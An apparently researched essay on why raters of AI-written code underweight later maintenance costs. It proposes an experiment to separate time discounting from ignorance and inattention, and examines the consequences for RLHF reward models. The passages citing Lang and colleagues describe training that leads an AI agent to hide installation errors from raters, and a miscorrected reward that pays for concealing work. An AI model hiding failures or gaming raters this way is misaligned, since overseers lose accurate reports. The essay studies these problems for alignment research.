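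In interviews, participants mostly attributed their changes of mind to what they had learned. One had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then found out it had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. Missing knowledge explains these accounts much better than fading impatience does. But the study had no group that rated again after the same delay without a related event or a reminder of the conversation, so we can't separate the effect of new information from that of time. The repeated questions also made at least one participant more critical of AI in general.

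Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't measure objective outcomes, and they accept that some revisions could reflect hindsight bias, the feeling after learning how something turned out that you should have seen it coming. BITE also puts conversations about coding in its untracked "other" category, so the trial provides little evidence about maintenance.

Larger studies have asked the same people twice, though for other reasons. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), about 320 people rated how likely they were to recommend the help they had received with setting goals. People who had used an AI chatbot scored it 0.86 standard deviations higher than a control group did right afterwards, but only 0.32 higher two weeks later. The control group makes this drop more convincing than a before-and-after comparison would, because a general decline in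 enthusiasm would lower both groups' scores. Yet the chatbot helped people make progress on their goals, so the smaller gap needn't mean that they discovered a hidden drawback. The first ratings may just have reflected a pleasant conversation.

People's first impressions of a chatbot session sometimes last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that 62% of people who used a chatbot after a breakup had a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19% of a control group. Among those who responded a week later, the figures were 56% and 23%.

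*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of these follow-ups, with 2,302 participants in the UK. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and rated the conversation, and the researchers contacted them again two to three weeks later. About 95% took part in the follow-up, and three quarters of those who had received advice said they had followed it. The people who received advice were no better off in the long run than those who had chatted about their hobbies. The follow-up asked about well-being and whether people had acted on the advice, but it didn't ask them to rate the conversation again, so it doesn't show whether they changed their minds about the chatbot. Adding that question would have provided a much better test than the 71 pairs from BITE.

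A delayed rating helps only if the rater recognises the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, describes people who sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately. It also describes people who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some of them lost money or damaged their relationships, but most went on believing the theories. Consequences can be just as hard to trace in code. A colleague who spends 2.5 hours finding out why two delivery dates conflict may fix the problem without learning that patch A caused it. The rater who approved the patch may never hear about the problem.

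## Which experiment would tell discounting from its rivals?

When raters rate an output again after seeing its real consequences, the delay is gone, but they have also learned new facts. We therefore can't tell from their second ratings whether impatience or ignorance shaped the first. An experiment can separate the two if the researcher changes the facts raters have, the date of the consequences and the raters' attention one at a time.

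One set of ratings can't do this, however large it is. Suppose that the average weight a group of raters gives to a deferred cost is

weight = D × m × K

D is the discount factor for the cost's date. K is the share of raters who know about the cost, and m is the fraction of it that those raters take into account. If each hour of work is worth a point and the weight is 0.2, patch A's 10 hours of maintenance lower its average score by 2 points instead of 10. Very different groups of raters could produce that drop:

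| Raters | D | m | K | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Inattentive | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Uninformed | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Some of each | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

More ratings would make the 0.2 more precise, but we still wouldn't know which row it came from. We couldn't tell from the spread of the scores either, because inattention can be all-or-nothing, as missing knowledge is.

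Research on consumers has the same problem. In *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, Handel and Schwartzstein (2018) looked at studies of people who lose money by not using available information. They found that most of the highly cited papers assume a single cause or lump several together.

### Eight patches and a rule change

Patch A repeats the program's delivery-date function. In the version of the example where this repetition causes extra work, each change to the delivery rules adds 2.5 hours. An experiment needs only one such change, and the researcher can set it for today, next month or next year to vary when the extra work falls, without changing the code.

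Using 2.5 hours of extra work instead of 10 also means it can all be done today. *How Soon Is Now?* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2017) suggests that some money experiments found little present bias because the researchers had slightly delayed the earlier payment to make both payments equally inconvenient to collect. So in the "now" version, the rules should change today and the extra work should start as soon as the review ends.

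Each rater gives each of eight different patches a score out of 100. Four are flawed versions, which repeat an existing function, and four are clean versions, which call it instead. The researcher prepares both versions of every patch and randomly assigns which one each rater sees. The drop caused by the flaw is the clean versions' average score minus the flawed versions' average. We assume this drop is 10 points when raters count the 2.5 hours in full.

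The project notes beside each patch give the date of the next rule change: today, in one month, in 12 months or in 13. Each rater sees one flawed and one clean patch with each date, and can open the rest of the program to look for existing functions. The researcher also assigns each rater at random to one of three groups:

- The no-help group gets only the patches and the notes.
- The reminder group also reads "Please consider the maintenance work that each patch will cause", with no facts about any patch.
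- The stated-cost group sees a figure for every patch, either "Extra work when the rules change: 2.5 hours" or the same line with 0 hours.

Finally, half of the raters in each group read that they will make the rule change themselves, and the other half read that a colleague will. In a stricter version, the researcher would pick one patch at random and have someone actually do the work on the stated date. That is feasible for today and next month, but many participants would be hard to reach after 13 months.

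Much of this design comes from *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. The experiment randomly varied whether each piece's author was described as junior or very senior, and whether the author was said to have used AI. Engineers rated identical code about 0.15 points higher on a standardised scale when the author was described as very senior, while the AI note had no detectable effect. A line of text beside the code can therefore change ratings, which the stated-cost group relies on.

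### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the weight each explanation predicts, where 1 means the full 10-point drop. Every column has a weight of 0.2 for an ordinary rating, where nobody mentions the drawback and it appears after 12 months. Producing that weight requires a yearly δ of 0.2 for steady (exponential) discounting, a k of 4 per year for hyperbolic discounting, and a β of 0.21 with a yearly δ of 0.95 for present bias.

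| Group and date of the cost | Steady discounting | Hyperbolic | Present bias | Missing knowledge | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No help, 12 months | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reminder, 12 months | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Stated, now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated, 1 month | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated, 12 months | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
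| Stated, 13 months | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The two combinations that best separate discounting from its rivals are an immediate drawback that is hard to see (no help, now) and a distant drawback in plain view (stated, 12 months). Discounters take off 10 points for the hidden immediate drawback and 2 for the visible distant one. Raters who lack the knowledge or don't think of the drawback take off more for the visible distant one. A researcher who can run only a small study should test these two combinations, with the stated immediate drawback as a baseline.

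The reminder separates the two rivals from each other, since it helps only raters who already know about the original function.

Varying whether the rater or a colleague does the work gives another test of present bias. Present bias predicts a large difference between "now" and "one month" for raters who will do the work, and little or none for raters who won't, because they have no unpleasant task to put off. Raters may also care less about a colleague's time in general, but that lowers the score drop by the same proportion at every date, so it doesn't change the ratio between the drops at two dates.

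In the no-help group, raters who will do the work have more reason to search the program for problems. If they mark it down more for the hidden flaw at every date, but treat the drawbacks they are told about as other raters do, the difference comes from their closer checking.

### Now or next month, in 12 months or 13

The four dates form a front-end delay design. Both gaps are one month, and only one of them starts in the present.

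If w(t) is the weight on a stated cost t months away, the beta-delta model gives

w(1) / w(0) = β × δ^(1/12)

w(13) / w(12) = δ^(1/12)

Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves β. The equal gaps also keep out most of the calculation errors that Enke and colleagues found.

| Explanation | w(1) / w(0) | w(13) / w(12) | w(12) / w(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady discounting | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
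| Hyperbolic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Present bias | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Missing knowledge or inattention | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is needed because the hyperbolic curve, like present bias, falls faster at the start. Dividing the curve's first two ratios gives 0.8, which someone might report as β. The last column would reveal the mistake, because it is 0.27 for the hyperbolic curve and close to 1 for present bias.

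In practice, the comparison of 12 months with 13 is mainly a control. At 12 months the flaw lowers the rating by only about 2 points, and the extra month changes that by at most a quarter of a point, too little for a study of ordinary size to detect. A large drop between the two would fit none of these models and suggest raters were reacting to something else, such as 13 months falling in a different budget year.

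### When several causes act together

Real raters probably resemble the "some of each" row, with D at 0.8, m at 0.5 and K at 0.5. The design can recover all three numbers. The drops for this group would be 10 points for a stated cost now, 8 for a stated cost in 12 months, 4 with only a reminder and 2 with no help. Dividing neighbouring figures gives

D = 8 / 10 = 0.8

K = 4 / 8 = 0.5

m = 2 / 4 = 0.5

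The hidden immediate cost then tests whether the causes are independent. If they are, it should have a weight of m × K, or 0.25, and take 2.5 points off the score. If it takes off 5 points instead, then raters who know about the original function always think of it when the rules change today, but only half of them do when the change is a year away. Delay would be reducing attention, and anyone who looked only at the no-help group would mistake the effect for impatience.

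These calculations assume that the reminder raises attention to 1. If it works on only some of the raters who know about the cost, K comes out too low and m too high. To check, the researcher can ask all raters, after their last rating, whether each patch repeats anything already in the program. That question is more specific than the reminder, and it measures missing knowledge directly. The researcher should also record which files each rater opened, since a rater who never looked at the existing code may differ from one who looked and didn't recognise the duplicate.

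### What could spoil the test

A reminder to consider maintenance also tells raters what the researcher is interested in, which is hard to avoid. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* makes a similar point about missing product information. Cues help people, but they work by openly alerting them to what is missing.

The clean patches partly protect against raters who want to please the researcher. If these raters haven't noticed the duplicate, they don't know which patches to mark down, and lowering every score leaves the difference between flawed and clean patches the same. But a rater might search harder in order to please, find the duplicate, and so look like someone who had merely forgotten to think about it. Hiding the reminder in a list that also mentions speed, readability and tests would make the aim less obvious. For the same reason, Braz and colleagues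 told participants in their first experiment only that the study was about how to improve code review.

An experimenter can also measure how much such signals matter. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) told some participants that they expected people to do more of something than normal, and told others that they expected less. If any unintended signal is weaker than these messages, what people would have done without it lies between the two results. Across 11 standard tasks and about 19,000 participants, the gap between the results averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers said that participants would be doing them a favour by complying, the average gap rose to 0.6.

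If the standard deviation of patch scores is 20 points, those figures are 2.6 and 12 points. If a reminder increased the drop from 2 points to 10, the weaker kind of signal could not explain the 8-point effect, but the stronger kind could. Adding two groups, one told that the researchers expect harsher marks for maintenance and the other that they expect milder marks, would show how sensitive patch ratings are to such signals.

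Stating how much work an output will require can create a different error by making the work too prominent. Suppose a line reading "2.5 hours" makes raters count the work one and a half times, so they take off 15 points when the work is immediate. A rater who isn't shown the line, but notices the same work and weighs it correctly, takes off 10. The ratio, 10/15 or 0.67, looks like underweighting. Comparisons among raters who see the line don't have this problem, since the figure is equally prominent at every date.

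The researcher could measure the effect of salience by showing half of the stated-cost group the figure in a box and the other half the same figure in a list of six ordinary facts about the patch. If only knowledge and time preference affected the ratings, the two displays should produce the same drop in score. If the score drops more with the box, salience is affecting the ratings.

Raters also have to notice the date. Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had seen the AI note, and only 28 of the 238 reviews with the note mentioned AI in their comments, compared with 7 of the 236 without it. The null result could therefore be partly due to people overlooking the note. In the patch experiment, if D is really 0.2 but half of the raters miss the date and treat the work as immediate, the average weight is 0.6, and the raters seem much more patient than they are. Asking raters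 about the dates at the end would reveal this.

Doubt about the future is harder to remove. *How Soon Is Now?* recounts an old objection that participants in money experiments may not trust the experimenter to deliver the later payment. An immediate payment has no such risk, so doubt can look like present bias. Raters may likewise think that work due today is certain while next year's rule change might never happen. The notes can say that a signed contract fixes the date and that the company will keep the program, but raters may still allow for some risk.

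The researcher should therefore ask raters how likely they think the work is to happen. If work described as 12 months away has a weight of 0.6 and raters on average give it a 75% chance of happening, the discount factor is 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8. This adjustment assumes that raters treat a 75% chance of 2.5 hours of work the same as a certain three quarters of that work, which may not hold for people who dislike uncertainty.

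Even if raters are certain about the 2.5 hours, a front-end delay can't separate present bias from poor foresight. It can only show that raters treat the present specially when they know the size and date of the cost.

### How many raters?

The analysis can follow Butler and colleagues, who used a mixed-effects model, which allows for some raters being harsher than others. For patch scores, it would be

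score = rater's average + patch's average − a × w × flawed + error

Here "flawed" is 1 for a flawed patch and 0 for a clean one, w is the weight for that group and date, and a is the full drop of 10 points. The researcher estimates the drop for each combination, then divides the average drops to get D, m and K. Dividing separately for each rater would be a mistake, because one noisy score can bring a rater's baseline drop close to zero and make the ratio enormous. To see how uncertain the ratios are, the researcher can recalculate them for many random resamples of the raters. Registering the main comparisons in advance, which Butler and colleagues didn't do, would also be wise.

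The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 0.05 significance level. It assumes that the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for differences between raters' averages and between patches' averages. A pilot study would have to check that figure, because noisier scores would require a larger sample.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Raters needed |
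|---|---|---|
| Stated cost, now and 12 months, if D is 0.2 | 8 | About 100 |
| No help and reminder, if inattention is the only cause | 8 | About 50 in each group |
| No help and reminder, with some of each cause | 2 | About 800 in each group |
| Stated cost, now and 1 month, if β is 0.7 | 3 | About 700 |
| Stated cost, now and 1 month, if β is 0.9 | 1 | About 6,300 |

A sensible first study would have 150 raters in each of the three groups. The total of 450 is about as many as Butler and colleagues recruited. That would be enough to test whether one cause accounts for most of the underweighting when the weight is as low as 0.2. It would be too few to detect present bias of the size that effort experiments usually find (a β of about 0.9), but bias that small could explain only a little of such severe underweighting.

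Measuring β precisely calls for a separate study in which each rater scores 12 flawed patches with stated costs, six with costs due now and six with costs due in one month. This would reduce the number of raters needed from 6,300 to about 1,050. That study would also be a better place to compare raters' own work with a colleague's. If β is 0.7 for their own work and 1 for a colleague's, the comparison needs about 230 raters in each group.

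Developers are hard to recruit online. In Braz and colleagues' second experiment, 522 people opened the link and 150 provided usable data. At that rate, about 1,570 people would have to open the link to get 450 usable raters. Running the study inside a large company, as Butler and colleagues did, would probably be easier, but the results might apply only to that company's developers.

### The nearest studies so far

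Nobody appears to have published an experiment that takes an AI output with a drawback that takes effect later, and varies both when that happens and whether raters are told about the drawback. The closest is *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), in which participants read requests for personal advice and scored four anonymous replies to each, two from Reddit users and two from AI models. They then ranked the replies twice, once from best to worst overall and once by long-term benefit.

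Ranking replies for long-term benefit is a little like the reminder, because it directs people to later consequences without giving them any facts. But a reply could have ranked first overall and third for long-term benefit for several reasons. Raters might not have considered the long term until asked, or they might have considered it all along and cared more about immediate comfort. The replies stated no costs or dates that could distinguish these explanations.

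*Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for tests of which evidence improves the review of AI-written code, such as records of the AI's reasoning or of the checks someone ran. Such tests would vary what reviewers know but not when bad consequences occur. Gebreegziabher and colleagues argue that people making quick judgements rely on noticeable features such as fluency, and may judge differently after reflection, new information or experience of the consequences. The patch experiment would separate the effect of reflection from that of new information while the consequences are still in the future.

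Researchers could get some of the flawed patches from CodeThread, a framework introduced in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026). It starts with two solutions to the same task, one by a person and one by an AI agent. An agent then tries to make the next change to each. In some cases both solutions pass their own tests, but the next change works only on the human code. Complexity and length didn't fully account for such differences, so raters might struggle to see them, and the no-help group needs flaws that are hard to see.

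These pairs would make the experiment more realistic because someone has observed the problems that appear later. They are less suitable for the main comparison, since the two solutions may differ in many ways besides the flaw. The observed problem is also an agent's failure to make a change rather than hours of a person's time, so someone would have to measure how long developers take to make the same change before the stated-cost group could see a figure.

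## What goes wrong if a reward model assumes the wrong explanation?

Until someone runs an experiment like the one with eight patches, a developer who wants a reward model to give maintenance its proper weight has to guess why raters don't. Time discounting is a tempting guess because it is easy to correct for. The developer would estimate how much less weight raters give to later maintenance, then scale that weight back up.

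### Multiplying by five

In the earlier example of uninformed raters, one in five knows about the duplicate function in patch A and counts all 10 hours of its maintenance, while the rest count none. At one point per hour, the raters deduct an average of 2 points from the patch instead of 10. An analyst who mistakes this for discounting concludes that raters value work a year away at a fifth of its size, and multiplies the points deducted for all work due in a year by 5.

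This gives exactly the right answer for the duplicate. But suppose the patch also requires two other pieces of work, due at the same time. Renewing a security certificate will take 3 hours, and every rater knows this from the project notes. The patch also uses a library whose author is about to abandon it. Replacing the library will take 10 hours, and no rater knows this.

| Cost due in a year | Raters who know | True size | Points lost in the ratings | After multiplying by 5 |
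|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate function | 1 in 5 | 10 hours | 2 | 10 |
| Certificate renewal | All | 3 hours | 3 | 15 |
| Abandoned library | None | 10 hours | 0 | 0 |

The correction multiplies the certificate's penalty by five, so training would favour patches that take the user up to 15 hours today to avoid 3 hours of work next year. The library still has no penalty, because five times zero is zero. The correction also increases the reward for hiding work from raters. Replacing the certificate with an equally laborious task that no rater knows about would raise the score by 3 points before the correction and by 15 after it.

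The errors also depend on when a problem occurs. Under exponential discounting, a weight of 0.2 after one year means a weight of 0.04 after two, so the analyst multiplies the weight of problems two years away by 25 to undo the discount. If a duplicate will cause work in two years and one rater in five knows about it, it ends up with five times its proper weight. A bug that will crash the program this afternoon gets no correction, even if only one rater in five spots it.

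### What behaviour can't reveal

Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't tell the analyst which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person with a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for pairs that satisfy

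p(R) = π

Every possible reward function has a planner that fits, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. For example, all of these explanations fit a rater who always picks the patch that takes less work today:

- The rater wants the least total work but overlooks later work.
- The rater cares only about today's work and chooses well.
- The rater doesn't want anything in particular and picks the quicker patch out of habit.
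- The rater wants as much work as possible today and always picks the option they like least.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Bizarre explanations like the last two are short by this measure, since they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify each bias and its strength, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this without proving it. Reversing both what the person wants and how they pursue it adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a plausible set of wants from its exact opposite.

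The result assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour and environment perfectly, so extra data can't solve the problem. It also covers ratings of single outputs because it doesn't require a sequence of actions. We can treat each pair of patches as a situation and the choice between them as the action.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless, but they conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as sensible behaviour. The patch experiment relies on two such assumptions. The first is that raters who mark a patch down after reading "2.5 hours" do so because they learned something about the work, not because they dislike the number. The second is that a reminder affects what raters think about but not what they want. Most people would accept both assumptions, but the ratings can't prove them.

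### Knowing the discount curve isn't enough

Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that, even if an analyst knows a person's exact discount curve, it can be impossible to work out what the person wants from a series of actions.

Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). This person can buy a gym membership (worth −1), exercise at the next step (−16) and enjoy the benefits at the step after that (+30). Going home instead of buying or exercising is worth 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so the person buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate use the term "naive" for a person who fails to foresee this change of mind.

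A second person might enjoy buying memberships (+1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get no later benefit from it. This person also values buying at 1 and exercising at −1, and so behaves the same way as the first. Even an observer who knows the discount curve can't tell the two apart. But if we advised them without any discounting, we would tell the first to exercise, for a total of 13, and the second not to.

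Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments with several steps whenever the person's discounting over the first step differs from the discounting the analyst wants to use instead. They assume that every series of actions ends after a limited number of steps, that people choose better options more often, much as in the Bradley–Terry model, and that the person's actions affect how likely at least one later situation is.

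Whether ratings meet this last condition depends on how the analyst describes them. If the pick ends the process, there is no later situation and the theorem doesn't apply. The picks then reveal the gap in score between any two patches, but not how much discounting that gap already includes. If the analyst includes next year's maintenance as a later situation that picking patch A makes more likely, the condition holds. A loss of 2 points could then come from 10 hours of maintenance with a weight of 0.2, or from a dislike of the patch's style unrelated to maintenance.

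The patch experiment avoids this ambiguity by changing the date of a stated amount of work without changing the code. It also relies on the assumption that an hour of work is worth the same number of points in every patch. Skalse and Abate don't assume this, since they let the reward take any value in any situation. Their result is a bigger problem for an AI system that learns from developers' behavior over several weeks, such as how often they put off tidying their code.

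### Reward models that allow for mistakes

An analyst can also include several explanations in one model and use the evidence to choose between them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2016) built models of people who may have false beliefs, inconsistent preferences over time, or both. They then used people's choices to infer their likely preferences, beliefs and biases.

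We can work through a small version of this for the patches. Suppose a rater is equally likely to be a discounter who gives next year's work a weight of 0.2, or a patient rater who doesn't know about the duplicate. The rater picks patch A over patch B. A discounter would do this 50% of the time and an uninformed rater 88% of the time, so the probability that the rater is uninformed rises to 64%. The rater then sees a similar pair with the 10 hours stated and picks the patch without maintenance. A discounter would again do this 50% of the time, but a patient rater would almost always do it, so the probability rises to 78%.

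This calculation can distinguish only between the explanations it includes. An inattentive rater who knew about the duplicate would probably make the same two picks, and the model would wrongly classify them as uninformed.

Evans and colleagues also gave people the choices they had given their model and asked them to infer preferences. Like the model, people explained some choices as systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when people agree in such judgements, they must rely on shared assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

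Raters may also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

### What raters believe they are rating

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only part of what an AI system did. These raters form a belief about the rest and judge the output by its expected value under that belief.

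Suppose raters who see no sign of a duplicate function in a patch still think there is a 20% chance that it contains one, which would cause 10 hours of work. They take 2 points off every such patch, whether or not it contains a duplicate. They take off 10 points if someone points out a duplicate. A standard reward model learns that a duplicate lowers the rating by 8 points. A model that includes the 20% belief can recover the true difference between a flawed and a clean patch. The 8 points are 80% of that difference, so it is 8/0.8, or 10 points.

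If the analyst mistakenly puts the belief at 25%, the answer is 8/0.75, or about 10.7. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about raters' beliefs generally lead to small errors in the inferred values, as long as the correct beliefs would identify those values. The correct beliefs can't identify them if no rater ever finds out about a duplicate, because every patch then loses the same 2 points and the ratings fit any penalty for a duplicate, including none. The abandoned library has this problem, which no model of the rater can solve.

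A reward model that ignores raters' beliefs can teach an AI system to exploit those beliefs. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of what it did. The agent can hide error messages. If raters are too quick to assume success when the log shows no errors, training favours hiding failures. In another example, raters are too quick to suspect failure when the log omits details, and training favours a long log that they would rather not read. Raters who suspect that every patch contains a hidden duplicate might similarly encourage long explanations of why it doesn't.

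Lang and colleagues tested their correction with simulated raters in four versions of these examples. Standard training led to a poor action in all four. Training that accounted for the raters' beliefs led to the best action in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

People can also misjudge an output they see in full. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the approach to such cases. They describe an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An analyst who knows what the raters believed can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

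In the same way, a high score for patch A from someone who thinks it needs no maintenance is evidence about maintenance-free patches. The ratings can show how much people mind an hour of work, but the number of hours has to come from another source, such as measurements of similar code. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical. They accept that nobody can describe a real person's beliefs exactly, and they suggest using large AI models to approximate those beliefs.

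### What raters believe the AI can do

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied a different kind of belief, raters' beliefs about what an agent can do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car drives well. Raters who overestimate the car's ability may prefer the short road, and training on their preference could cause a car that drives poorly to go off the cliff.

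One study recruited 259 people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would favour the cautious drives more about two thirds of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers people said they were extremely confident about.

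In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 points on average when the rater knew this, but 3.47 when the rater assumed half its moves were random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness they tested.

Such beliefs could affect ratings of patch A. A rater who expects an AI agent to handle next year's rule changes in a few minutes has little reason to mark the patch down. The high score would look like steep discounting but would come from a belief about how much work a person will have to do. If the belief is correct, multiplying the maintenance by 5 penalises the patch for work that nobody will do. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an AI system's known limitations or showing them how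 its latest version behaves.

### Training the raters to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people rate the way a reward model assumes. Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move and earns points for coins and for reaching the destination.

The researchers mainly encouraged two ways of rating. One, partial return, counts only the points earned on the route shown. The other, regret, measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, which depends on where the vehicle ends up. A person who rates by partial return ignores everything after the route ends, however patient they are.

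| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. In another experiment, which added random events to the game, a new question significantly shifted people towards rating by regret, but not towards the intended way of rating.

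Getting people to rate the way a model assumes didn't always produce a better reward model either. When people learned to rate by partial return and then rated routes in the same game, reward models trained on their ratings did worse than those trained on the control group's.

Most raters of language models judge a single response, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between these ways of rating then largely disappear. Developers could still borrow the idea by training raters to judge only what a patch does today, then subtracting a separate estimate of the work needed to maintain it. Raters would no longer have to forecast anything, though the results above suggest that changing the question may not stop them from trying.

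### A remedy for each cause

| Why the cost counts for too little | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Raters don't know about it | State the cost, or simulate the outcome before they rate |
| Raters know but don't think of it | Remind them, or state the cost |
| Something else stands out more | Show immediate and deferred costs in the same form and place |
| Raters misjudge what the AI will be able to do | Tell them about its abilities and limits |
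| Raters have a present bias that users don't want the AI to follow | Measure β with stated costs, then divide later costs by it |
| Users prefer earlier benefits | Keep the discount |

A developer who isn't sure of the cause should start by telling raters about the losses. This solves most of the problem if raters were uninformed or inattentive, and otherwise lets the developer measure the discounting. A wrong guess then wastes some effort, but it doesn't make a 3-hour loss look like 15 hours. In the example with three losses, patient raters would deduct 10, 3 and 10 points, if someone had found out about the library.

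### When to keep the discount

A reward model that counts every hour equally can favour an output the user doesn't want. Suppose a user needs a working program for a demonstration tomorrow and would gladly do 3 hours of work next year to save 2 hours today. If the user gives next year's work a weight of 0.6, those 3 hours count as 1.8, less than the 2 hours saved today. Without discounting, the reward model would favour the patch that takes 2 hours longer today because it saves 3 hours next year.

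The discount should be estimated from the users' own choices, since they will do the work, and they should know the sizes and dates of the outcomes when they choose. The developer can then calculate the penalty for later work with the earlier formula, a × q × h × D(t), using the users' discount weight for D(t) and separate estimates of the hours (h) and the chance that the work will happen (q). Keeping q separate from D(t) lets the developer update the penalty when the team decides to keep or scrap the program.

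The model can keep a modest discount and still count most of the maintenance. With a yearly weight of 0.95, patch A's 10 hours count as 9.5.

Present bias is harder to handle because the same user wants different things at different times. Someone may decide on Monday that the assistant should always write code that is easy to maintain, then want the quickest patch on Friday afternoon. Skalse and Abate note that "better" behaviour no longer has a single clear meaning when preferences change like this. One user might want help keeping to the plan, while another might think Friday's deadline is a good reason to change it. A developer could let users choose in advance whether the assistant should follow the plan or their latest request.
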